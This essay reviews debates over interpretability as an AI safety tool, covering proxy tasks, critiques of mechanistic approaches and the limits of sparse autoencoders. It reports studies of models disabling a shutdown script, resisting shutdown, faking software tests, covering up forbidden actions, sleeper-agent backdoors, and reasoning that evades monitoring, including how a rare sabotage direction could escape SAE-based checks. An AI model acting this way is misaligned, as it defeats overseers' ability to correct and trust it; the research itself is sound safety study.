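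Under the new approach, researchers start with a North Star, the team's term for a safety problem they want to solve for future models. One example is stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Since the future models don't exist yet, the researchers look for a proxy task, a related problem they can measure on a current model. They might take a model that already behaves differently in tests and try to make it stop. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star.

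They then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe, and steering (adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting one). They try more complicated methods only after these have failed. The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used a single pair of prompts to find a direction, then subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested.

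The team's own study of shutdown shows how much simple methods can explain. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer and told it that the machine would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which some models do even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, the chain of thought suggested that Gemini was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow and sometimes put the maths first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

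The researchers did not need to look inside the model to explain its behaviour. Their explanation also passed a fair test by correctly predicting which change to the prompt would end the behaviour, but it may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, and Google DeepMind's team could only speculate about why.

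Researchers can also use a proxy task to test their understanding. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

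The team's case for proxy tasks draws on its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first mainly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The team later tried SAEs on practical tasks, and only then found that they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept researchers could already name.

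In a companion post, Google DeepMind applies the same thinking to what interpretability should try to prove. The team considers interpretability good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, so it aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model puts a security flaw into important code, researchers would try to find out whether it was scheming or merely confused. They can answer that question about a single event without understanding the rest of the model.

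The team also hopes that such investigations will produce evidence strong enough to justify serious action. The AI control researcher who replied to Nanda doubted that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. The shutdown study partly supports this doubt, because its most persuasive evidence was a change in Gemini's behaviour.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

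A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

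Part of the reason is that developers have more misbehaviour to explain. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and his team has put a lot of work into answering them.

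He also expects that monitoring models by reading what they write will become harder. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of their thinking, developers will need tools that examine the models' activations directly.

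In 2025 Nanda could treat the chain of thought as easier to examine than the model's internals, and Gemini's written reasoning was enough to solve the shutdown puzzle. The same investigation would be harder with a model that resolved the conflict between its instructions without writing out its reasoning. As the chain of thought gets less informative, interpretability becomes a more important safeguard, even if its tools haven't improved.

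Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency and don't imply that full understanding is impossible. His team continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise, and Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons also came from Anthropic. Still, Anthropic, whose chief executive had predicted a reliable "MRI" for AI models by 2035, now wants much of its interpretability research to produce useful results well before then.

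### What proxy tasks can miss

Proxy tasks are a better guide than reconstruction error because they measure something closer to what developers want, but they are still measured on today's models. Google DeepMind's team warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks. A lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

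This weakness is hard to remove by collecting better examples, because researchers can only test a lie detector on lies they know about. The team suggests using cases that arise naturally, such as a model answering questions about software tests it faked, but somebody first has to establish that the model was being deceptive. A detector may therefore score highest on the kinds of deception that developers already know how to catch.

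Researchers learn more when a method fails on a proxy task than when it succeeds. If it can't find a lie they know is there, it probably won't find a better-hidden one, but it may succeed just because the case was easy.

The approach can also lead researchers to put off an important problem because they cannot measure progress on it well. Google DeepMind's team thinks AI developers will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, whose chain of thought would be impossible to read. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important. But nobody knows what the models will look like, so the team thinks it is hard to do much useful work on them yet, and it generally advises waiting on problems without good proxy tasks. Waiting may be a sensible use of researchers' time, but it could leave them little time to prepare if the change comes quickly.

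### The reply from those who want full understanding

Gao's warning that a method may fail unexpectedly if nobody knows why it works applies directly to the pragmatic programme. For example, the researchers who steered a model against test awareness had a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind's team sees this as evidence that partial understanding is enough. The team also acknowledges that the direction the researchers subtracted might have affected concepts related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness. It doubts that this happened, but cannot be sure without understanding the mechanism.

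Another objection is that requiring a practical purpose can prevent important discoveries. A commenter on the team's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. The team replies that it may be giving up some breakthroughs and that some researchers should keep working from curiosity alone, but it thinks the field already has too many such researchers relative to their value. It also lets its own researchers explore freely, but aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found something testable.

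Jack Lindsey's earlier work suggests that researchers can test their ideas on objective tasks too soon. According to Google DeepMind's team, he finds such tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. In one project he supervised, the researchers started by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is and spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then could they test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team admires this work but attributes its success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

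Cammarata defends the ambitious programme differently. He says that interpretability began by studying networks' own neurons and circuits, and turned to extracting features with a second model only because the neurons looked hopelessly tangled. If he is right that they are not tangled, the disappointing record of SAEs is evidence against one way of seeking full understanding, but much weaker evidence against the goal itself. Google DeepMind's team is willing to judge ambitious methods as it judges simple ones, by whether they help with real tasks. Shone and Dunlap's use of neurons to find hidden behaviours is a modest success by that standard.

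One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it might contain. Gao's team does something similar on a small scale when it sets everything outside a circuit to average values. The AI control researcher replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda added that a feature can mean something slightly different from its label, so part of the model may look understood when it isn't. He thought a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, and that the proposal could plausibly help if researchers reached that level of understanding, but his main concern was whether they could.

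## The view that measurable work avoids the hard part

Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind lowered their expectations of interpretability but kept working on it. Other critics doubt that it deserves so much of the field's effort. They think researchers favour it because it produces visible results, and that these results do little to help developers build a model that doesn't deceive them.

### The 2023 critique

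Charbel-Raphaël, who taught courses on AI safety, made the case at length in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He began by criticising Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. He preferred to overstate his claims so that readers would dispute specific points.

Charbel-Raphaël's main claim about deception was that auditing a model for it with interpretability was "out of reach". He relied partly on a ladder of eight levels of interpretability proposed by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Only the top two levels would give developers some way to deal with deceptive models, and Charbel-Raphaël thought the field had reached level two. Even the IOI circuit, one of the field's best results, explained only why a small model preferred the name "Mary" to "John" in certain sentences. It didn't explain why the model was considering those two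 names, and he could not see how such work would lead to detecting deception.

Better tools would not remove his objection to enumerative safety, the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that plans violence or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. A model's awareness of its own situation probably consists of ordinary knowledge, such as the date, its location and what its users want, and a model without this knowledge would be much less useful. A complete list could therefore contain nothing alarming even if the model was dangerous. Three years later, Nanda made nearly the same point with the example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks.

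Charbel-Raphaël also quoted an argument from Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to seize it, but still do so when an opportunity arises. Until then, it may behave well around its overseers because that is usually a good way to gain influence. If so, its activations would contain no plan for researchers to find.

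### How the critique has held up

After Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his essay claim by claim. The SAEs had worked much better than he expected, and he admitted he had been too confident in dismissing the idea of listing features. He now thought it was a little too strong to call auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", and preferred to say that such auditing was much simpler without interpretability. He also largely withdrew his warning that publishing interpretability research would help developers build more capable models. He stood by his claim that interpretability had not reliably predicted anything about future systems.

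The planted-flaw exercise that Amodei cited and Shone and Dunlap's work on hidden knowledge also count against the "out of reach" claim. But in both cases the researchers caused the concealment themselves, and a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it might be harder to catch.

The objection to enumerative safety has aged better. In his review, Charbel-Raphaël gave the example of a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. If researchers train an SAE on text without the trigger, he expects it to show no deception feature at all, however well it reconstructs that text. (He conceded that the example might be a bit unfair, because the sleeper agent's own training does include the bad behaviour.)

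Charbel-Raphaël's preferred alternative, monitoring models' written reasoning, has fared worse. In 2023 he expected that the first human-level systems would need written reasoning to work out any effective plan for a catastrophe. He gave about a 60% chance that models would reason in mostly readable text, and thought monitoring that text would be far easier than examining activations. His forecast looked right for some time, but the 2026 models that Lindsey describes can do more without writing out their reasoning, or write reasoning that is harder to monitor. He had also urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable, and that advice now looks more important than his forecast.

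### Searching where the light is

Charbel-Raphaël also thought too many newcomers chose interpretability. At the end of one 2023 training programme for AI safety researchers, 14 of the 16 projects were about it, and one organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its others. He suspected that people with a background in mathematics or machine learning, himself included, had taken it up because it suited their skills, without asking much about whether it would help.

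In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth offers a general explanation for choices like these. He compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines a newcomer, Alice, who works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time, without anyone being dishonest, the field fills up with people like Bob.

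Wentworth thinks researchers also flinch away from hard problems. A researcher may notice that a model could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, see no way to begin, and return to easier work. She can then tell herself that her work will help with near-term AI systems, and that those systems will solve the harder problem.

Interpretability produces many of the results that would encourage Bob to continue. A researcher can publish a lower reconstruction error even if it has nothing to do with deception. One commenter on Nanda's May 2025 essay thought the AI safety community had invested too heavily in tractable approaches, including interpretability and testing, at the expense of broader alignment problems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said the field was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though he thought it still needed people. Surveys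 can reinforce the preference for tractable work. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, tries to include early and obscure work but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about.

In his essay, Wentworth largely assumes that the popular work is useless and links to his arguments for this elsewhere. He acknowledges that the selection he describes would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. One reviewer thought that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritizing problems they can make progress on.

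Wentworth, the source of the best-known image for this criticism, also largely exempts interpretability from it. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he told Gao that most interpretability research is bad but that the selection pressures there don't seem too harmful. His main worry about interpretability is that it will take too long. If the world had about ten times as long as he expects, he would consider the field plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment. Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on the same essay, thought it described the same failure he had written about in interpretability.

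### Whether interpretability can find deception

Sceptics often conflate three claims: that interpretability cannot find deception, that simpler methods are better at finding it, and that finding it would not tell anyone how to build an honest model. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that risks often arise in cases that no simple rule covers, which neat explanations tend to leave out. That gives one reason to doubt that interpretability can find deception, which Nanda had guessed belongs to the clean part of a model. Someone with experience in neuroscience, commenting on Nanda's essay, raised a related doubt. Many interpretability researchers seem to assume that neuroscientists would understand the brain if they could record every neuron and run any experiment they liked. The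 commenter thought that the basic obstacles would remain and that interpretability faces them too.

Some sceptics go further and argue that a network could hide deception as securely as encryption hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such networks are possible in principle but denies that training is likely to produce them. The algorithms that networks learn have to be learnable, which makes them less like well-designed codes. This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability is impossible, but it is less reassuring about a future model that understands the tools and deliberately works around them.

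Hubinger's point about dormant deception also has a partial answer. Researchers can use a honeypot to give the model a reason to form a deceptive plan, then examine its activations while it decides what to do. They may learn little if the model recognizes the test.

Another commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that developers could manage with much less than a complete search, because a model close enough to being aligned should help make its successor more aligned, while a deceptive model would try to pass on its own goals. Developers would then only need to know whether deception was rising or falling from one generation to the next. This is an easier target, but the problem of coverage remains, because developers would measure a fall in deception if each generation hid it better than the last.

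### Whether simpler methods find it better

Charbel-Raphaël's broadest claim was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he would expect that the discovery came mainly from ordinary prompting. He also complained that people judge interpretability by a more generous standard than other research. In 2023 researchers found effective attacks on the safeguards of leading models without examining the models' internals. He thought AI safety researchers would have been wildly excited if interpretability had produced the same result. When he reviewed the essay, he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional ones at a practical task on a realistic model.

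The disappointing results that led Google DeepMind's team away from SAEs support him. However, the methods simpler than SAEs include both prompting, which ignores the model's internals, and probes, which read its activations. Nanda reports that probes often beat SAEs, which is evidence against complicated methods but in favour of looking inside the model. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël was unsure whether steering counted as interpretability. By the time of his review, he thought methods of that kind might give developers better control of their models, and he had been surprised that simple probes caught sleeper agents. Interpretability's record therefore looks much worse to someone who excludes its simplest tools.

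*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts, defends a broad definition of interpretability. He points out that researchers who studied oddities in attention mechanisms used what they learned to make fundamental improvements to models. Much of this work was informal and relied on intuition, but he counts it as interpretability. He still takes from the sceptics the lesson that researchers should look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. His example shows that looking inside models can be useful, although a better attention mechanism is little evidence of whether anyone can detect deception.

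### Whether finding deception would help prevent it

Charbel-Raphaël compares perfectly reading the mind of a model that is plotting against its developers to reading the mind of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He says this would not make anyone feel safe, and he would rather not create Voldemort. He adds that people fully understand how nuclear weapons work and are still in danger from them. The AI control researcher who replied to Nanda raised the more practical difficulty that developers may want to get useful work out of a model they already know is scheming, and interpretability doesn't obviously help with that.

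One commenter replied to Charbel-Raphaël that developers achieve safety by design through understanding what happens inside their networks, so prevention depends on the research he wants to deprioritise. Another noted that two of his objections, that the research could also help build more capable models and that models might learn to fool the tools, apply to any technique for building aligned models. On this reading, he is really arguing against building such models soon. This is close to his stated position, since he hopes to slow AI development through a stronger safety culture and reconsider in a couple of decades.

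The sceptics are right that detecting deception doesn't fix it. A probe that labels a model deceptive gives the developer a valuable reason not to release it, but doesn't show how to train a better one. An account of how the deception arose could identify the training that caused it. The objection is stronger against detectors than against Gao's programme, which aims for that kind of account but is much further from succeeding. Charbel-Raphaël himself writes that nobody has claimed that solving interpretability would remove all the danger.

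### What would count against the research itself

Some of the criticism is about exaggeration. Charbel-Raphaël warns that interpretability can give people a false sense of control, and that some safety research mainly serves to make AI companies look responsible. Another critic thought that a claim such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" could help persuade the public or officials that researchers have solved interpretability, or soon will. If exaggeration is the problem, researchers should describe their results more carefully, but they need not stop producing them.

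A stronger objection would be that progress on the measurable problems doesn't carry over to the hard one. In reply to Wentworth, Gao points to the history of language models. Critics used to say that neural networks learned only the surface of language and that larger ones were not progress toward real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the paper showing how predictably models improve with scale went almost unnoticed at first. Both proved very important. Gao thinks interpretability could turn out the same way or be a dead end, and that nobody can tell yet. Wentworth judges a piece of work by whether it is general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed.

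Researchers could partly check this with blind tests. If methods that kept improving on the standard measures repeatedly got no better at finding concealed flaws, the sceptics would have strong evidence. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when sparse autoencoders with an impaired component scored almost as well as ordinary ones, but that result concerns one family of tools.

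The sceptics could also try to show that interpretability draws people away from work that would have achieved more. This is harder to show if Wentworth is right that progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, which most newcomers lack. Most people who work on interpretability would then not have solved those problems anyway, and the loss is mainly money and attention. Working without measurable results also has risks. One commenter quoted Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, who says that people reason badly through long abstract arguments without regular contact with reality. But in a separate comment about the skills the field needs, someone pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. A person who agreed added that funders would have trouble deciding whom to support if good work can be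 hard to evaluate for years.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that even successful research could do harm. In his view, company leaders and governments will hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but not because of problems they don't understand, so solving the visible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the others. If leaders were withholding a model because nobody could see inside it, and a scan that found nothing wrong persuaded them to release it, the research could make things worse even if every measurement was correct.

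This depends on leaders waiting. One commenter doubted they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy their models regardless, better tools can't bring the date forward by much.

Dai also gives a counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some of the visible problems before they can work on the obscure ones. Dai would ask how strong that dependence is, and whether an even more obscure problem would be safer to work on. For interpretability the dependence seems fairly strong, because researchers have to develop their tools on flaws they can check before they have any reason to trust those tools on flaws they can't.

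## What the unexplained variance may contain

Nanda came to doubt the value of his team's early work on reconstructing activations more accurately. Whether such work could help find deception depends partly on what SAEs leave out. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct may be noise that the model doesn't use, but it may also include computation that matters for safety.

### How a rare feature disappears into an average

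Nothing in an SAE's training singles out dangerous features. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The double bars denote a vector's length, so ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. The bracket adds up the strengths of the active features, and *λ* sets how heavily that total is penalized.

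Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here E means an average over many tokens, and *x̄* is the average activation. The denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. An SAE that explains 65% of the variance has an FVU of 0.35.

Suppose a model's ordinary activations have a variance of 100. Another direction, active on one token in 10,000 with a size of 5, leads the model to sabotage the code it is writing. An SAE that misses this direction but reconstructs everything else perfectly would have a squared error of 5² = 25 on those tokens, or 25/10,000 = 0.0025 averaged over all tokens. It would still explain about 99.9975% of the variance.

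On the tokens where the direction is active, it amounts to a quarter of the model's ordinary activity. It barely affects the FVU only because the FVU is computed over all tokens, and the direction is inactive on 9,999 of every 10,000. Training also underweights rare directions, which helps explain why SAEs find the common features first.

Real SAEs leave far more than 0.0025% of the variance unexplained. If an SAE left 35% unexplained in this example, that remainder could contain 14,000 unrelated directions of the same size and rarity.

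The FVU can also mislead because language models produce a few enormous activations, which attract attention to particular tokens and depend little on the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these outliers can make most of the variance lie along a single direction. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, that direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can get an excellent score by reconstructing that direction well. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

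If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU for everything else is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor is roughly 890. Researchers can mostly fix this problem by rescaling each activation to a standard length or filtering out the extreme ones, and several published collections of SAEs, including OpenAI's for GPT-2, show almost no distortion after such steps. Google's Gemma Scope 2 understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of about two. Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards, which reduced the remaining error by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

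### What the largest SAEs left over

The figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet dates from May 2024 and covers one middle layer of the model. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than Anthropic had used to train Claude 3 Sonnet. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

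A month later, OpenAI published a comparable attempt on GPT-4, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The team trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. They replaced the penalty with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero. Only 7% of their features were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE.

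Their error fell smoothly as they used more computing power, but the results fitted best to a curve that levels off above zero:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × *C*^(−0.084)

*C* is the computing power used to train the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the curve holds that far, an SAE trained with as much computing power as GPT-4 would leave about 15% of the variance unexplained, and no amount of computing power would bring the figure below 9%. Under another of their formulas, for SAEs trained until they stop improving, the floor is nearer 20% when 32 features are active per token, and somewhat lower if more may be active. The team was not sure at first that there should be a floor. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, so an SAE of a given size leaves out more as models grow.

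Variance is only a proxy for what the model uses. A more direct test is to replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model is running and measure how much worse it predicts text. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on the standard measure at the time, which compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If zeroing raised the model's prediction error by 10 units, an SAE that raised it by 0.18 would score 98.2%.

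Gao and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with the SAE inserted to ordinary models trained with less computing power. It predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4. The features captured a great deal of the model, but the reconstruction was missing much of what GPT-4 had learned in the last 90% of its training.

An SAE with lower error isn't always more useful. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features could explain all the variance by reserving one feature for each possible activation, but this would reveal nothing about the model. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less of the variance than ordinary ones but better preserve the model's predictions when researchers replace several layers at once.

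Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so neither result describes a current model. Delisle and Tan's November 2026 work on smaller models still left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, using ordinary SAEs with 64 active features per token. The three results should not be read as a trend, because they come from different models, layers and ways of preparing the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that researchers have used "dark matter" to name several quantities that are not interchangeable.

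### Errors that follow a pattern

The term "dark matter" comes from astronomy, where it means matter that astronomers infer from its effects but can't see. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether an SAE's errors have any structure. They used published SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each activation *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*, they computed the error vector *x* − *x̂*, which gives the size and direction of the error.

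They then tried to predict the error from the activation by linear regression, using 150,000 activations to fit the regression and the rest to test it. Linear regression is about the simplest prediction method, because each number it predicts is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. It typically predicted about half of the variation in the error vector (between 15% and 72%, depending on the SAE), though it should have failed if the errors were patternless. It predicted the size of the error even better, often accounting for more than 90% of the variation.

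The SAEs seem to be mostly failing to learn some large regions of the activation space. Their reconstructions were also about 10% too short, which would make part of the error a small copy of the activation. But this explains only part of the pattern, because the predicted errors pointed in a noticeably different direction from the activations.

Larger SAEs also had their largest errors in much the same places as smaller ones. If a small SAE's error on one token was twice its error on another, the same was usually true of a larger SAE, though both of its errors were smaller. This weakens the hope that a larger SAE will fix whatever a small one reconstructs badly. It also means that researchers can find the difficult passages with a small SAE, which takes less compute.

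Engels and colleagues next separated the error into the part the regression predicts and the part it doesn't, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger SAEs with about the same number of active features had lower total error but roughly the same nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank a little. The team concluded that the features an SAE has not yet learned are mostly in the linear part, because that part shrinks as SAEs learn more features. Making SAEs larger may never remove the nonlinear part.

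The team's other tests modestly supported the idea that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear error. The features from the nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

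Researchers don't yet know what the nonlinear part consists of. It may include concepts that no single direction can represent. Engels and others had already found that some language models arrange certain concepts in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and an SAE has to approximate a circle with a set of straight lines. This need not put a permanent lower limit on the error, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that an SAE can approximate a curve more and more closely by using more features.

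The SAE itself may cause some of the nonlinear error. When an SAE switches on the wrong features, it adds an error that depends on the activation in a complicated way, even if the activation is a simple sum of features. Some of the nonlinear error probably comes from earlier processing in the model. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted between 4% and 14% of it, which would be unlikely if the error were random.

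Dividing SAE error into linear and nonlinear parts doesn't show where a rare dangerous feature would fall. In principle, a direction the SAE missed belongs to the linear part, and a large enough SAE would learn it. But the regression that separates the two parts, like SAE training, minimises average error, and predicting a direction that is active on one token in 10,000 would barely reduce that error. The direction could easily end up in the nonlinear part.

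### Harmless noise or missed computation

There is a reasonable case that much of the unexplained variance doesn't matter. The SAE's objective penalises feature strength, so the SAE underestimates even the features it has found. If a feature has a true strength of 5 and each unit of strength adds a penalty of 2, the SAE does best by choosing the strength *a* that minimises (5 − *a*)² + 2*a*, which is 4. The missing unit counts as unexplained variance even though the SAE has found the feature. Templeton and colleagues thought that this effect, known as shrinkage, significantly harmed their SAEs. TopK avoids the penalty, but Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might also contain unstructured noise. No SAE could compress such noise into features, which would help explain why their curve levels off.

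An SAE's errors don't seem to be unusually damaging. Researchers once thought they were, because replacing activations with reconstructions made the model's predictions worse than random changes of the same size did. Engels and colleagues report that this difference disappeared in later studies, which used more realistic changes as a comparison, made in the direction from one real activation to another.

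At least some of the reconstruction error is information that models use, even if the error is not especially harmful. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction while the model was running, and both parts improved its predictions roughly in proportion to their size. If the nonlinear part were noise that the model ignores, restoring it should have made little difference. GPT-4's poor performance with an SAE inserted also suggests that the reconstruction leaves out information the model uses.

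Researchers have also mistaken working parts of a model for noise before. SAEs are supposed to produce features that are rarely active, so the features that are active on 10–50% of all tokens can look like a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these dense features reflect something in the model. They removed the dense features' directions from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and hardly any dense features appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the dense ones came back.

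Some of these features had recognisable functions, such as tracking the position within a sentence or paragraph, or favouring words that begin with a particular letter. One pair affected the model's confidence in its prediction of the next word. The words on which this pair was active had no obvious pattern, so examining them would not have revealed this effect.

The strangest dense features seem to stand for different things in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened features of this kind, the model's continuation moved towards whatever the feature had stood for in that passage. A language model judging the results could nearly always tell which topic the continuation had moved towards when it saw examples from the same passage, but it was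 unsure in 53–80% of cases when the examples came from other passages. The team can't rule out that these features have a fixed but very abstract meaning. If their meaning does change with the text, no single label would be right for them, and a search through labels for "deception" would miss a feature that stood for deceiving the user in one conversation and for something innocent in the next.

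Dense features are part of what SAEs reconstruct, so they are a precedent for the unexplained variance, not direct evidence about it. Still, the evidence suggests that the remainder is a mixture of a good deal of approximation error and some computation that SAEs don't capture. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the proportions.

Even a good estimate of how much of the remainder is noise would not show whether the rest includes dangerous cognition. If 99% of the remainder in the worked example were noise, the other 1% could still contain 140 directions like the one that makes the model sabotage code. The average effect on the model's predictions can't rule them out either.

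Researchers can compute the error exactly for every token, so they know how much is missing and where, even if they don't know what it means. In the worked example, the squared error would jump from around 35 to around 60 whenever the missed direction was active. The size of the error is usually so predictable that such a jump might stand out. A monitor could flag these tokens for closer study by other methods, though it would presumably raise many false alarms, since any rare subject could have the same effect. The same information appears in attribution graphs as error nodes.

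### Whether the explained part reflects the model

A small amount of unexplained variance would be reassuring only if the SAE's features describe what the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues cast doubt on this by handicapping the SAE and finding that its scores barely fell. Heap, Lawson and colleagues handicapped the language model instead in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026).

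They took models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised versions. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples, then use that description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

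In the largest model the team tested, features from the randomised versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

A feature that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a randomised model is probably responding to the text. The model has learned nothing, but as long as it turns the word "Tuesday" into the same pattern every time, an SAE can find that pattern. The description "the word Tuesday" will then be accurate and score well, even though it describes the input text rather than any computation the model has learned.

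Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained models from randomised ones by measuring something else, whether each feature was active on a single word or on many different ones. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if the model was building up more abstract concepts, while in the randomised models they stayed tied to one word or a few. The scores also separated trained from randomised versions reasonably well for the smaller models, and earlier work using SAEs on models that play chess found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. The experiment shows that a high average score would not have established that the California feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was real, but it doesn't show that the feature is an illusion. Researchers who report such scores should report them for a randomised model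 as well.

Different SAEs also learn different features. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Paulo and Belrose, who trained several SAEs on the same activations from Llama-3-8B with different random starting points. Only about 30% of the features in one SAE had a close match in another. If SAEs were simply finding features that already existed in the model, two equally good SAEs ought to have more features in common.

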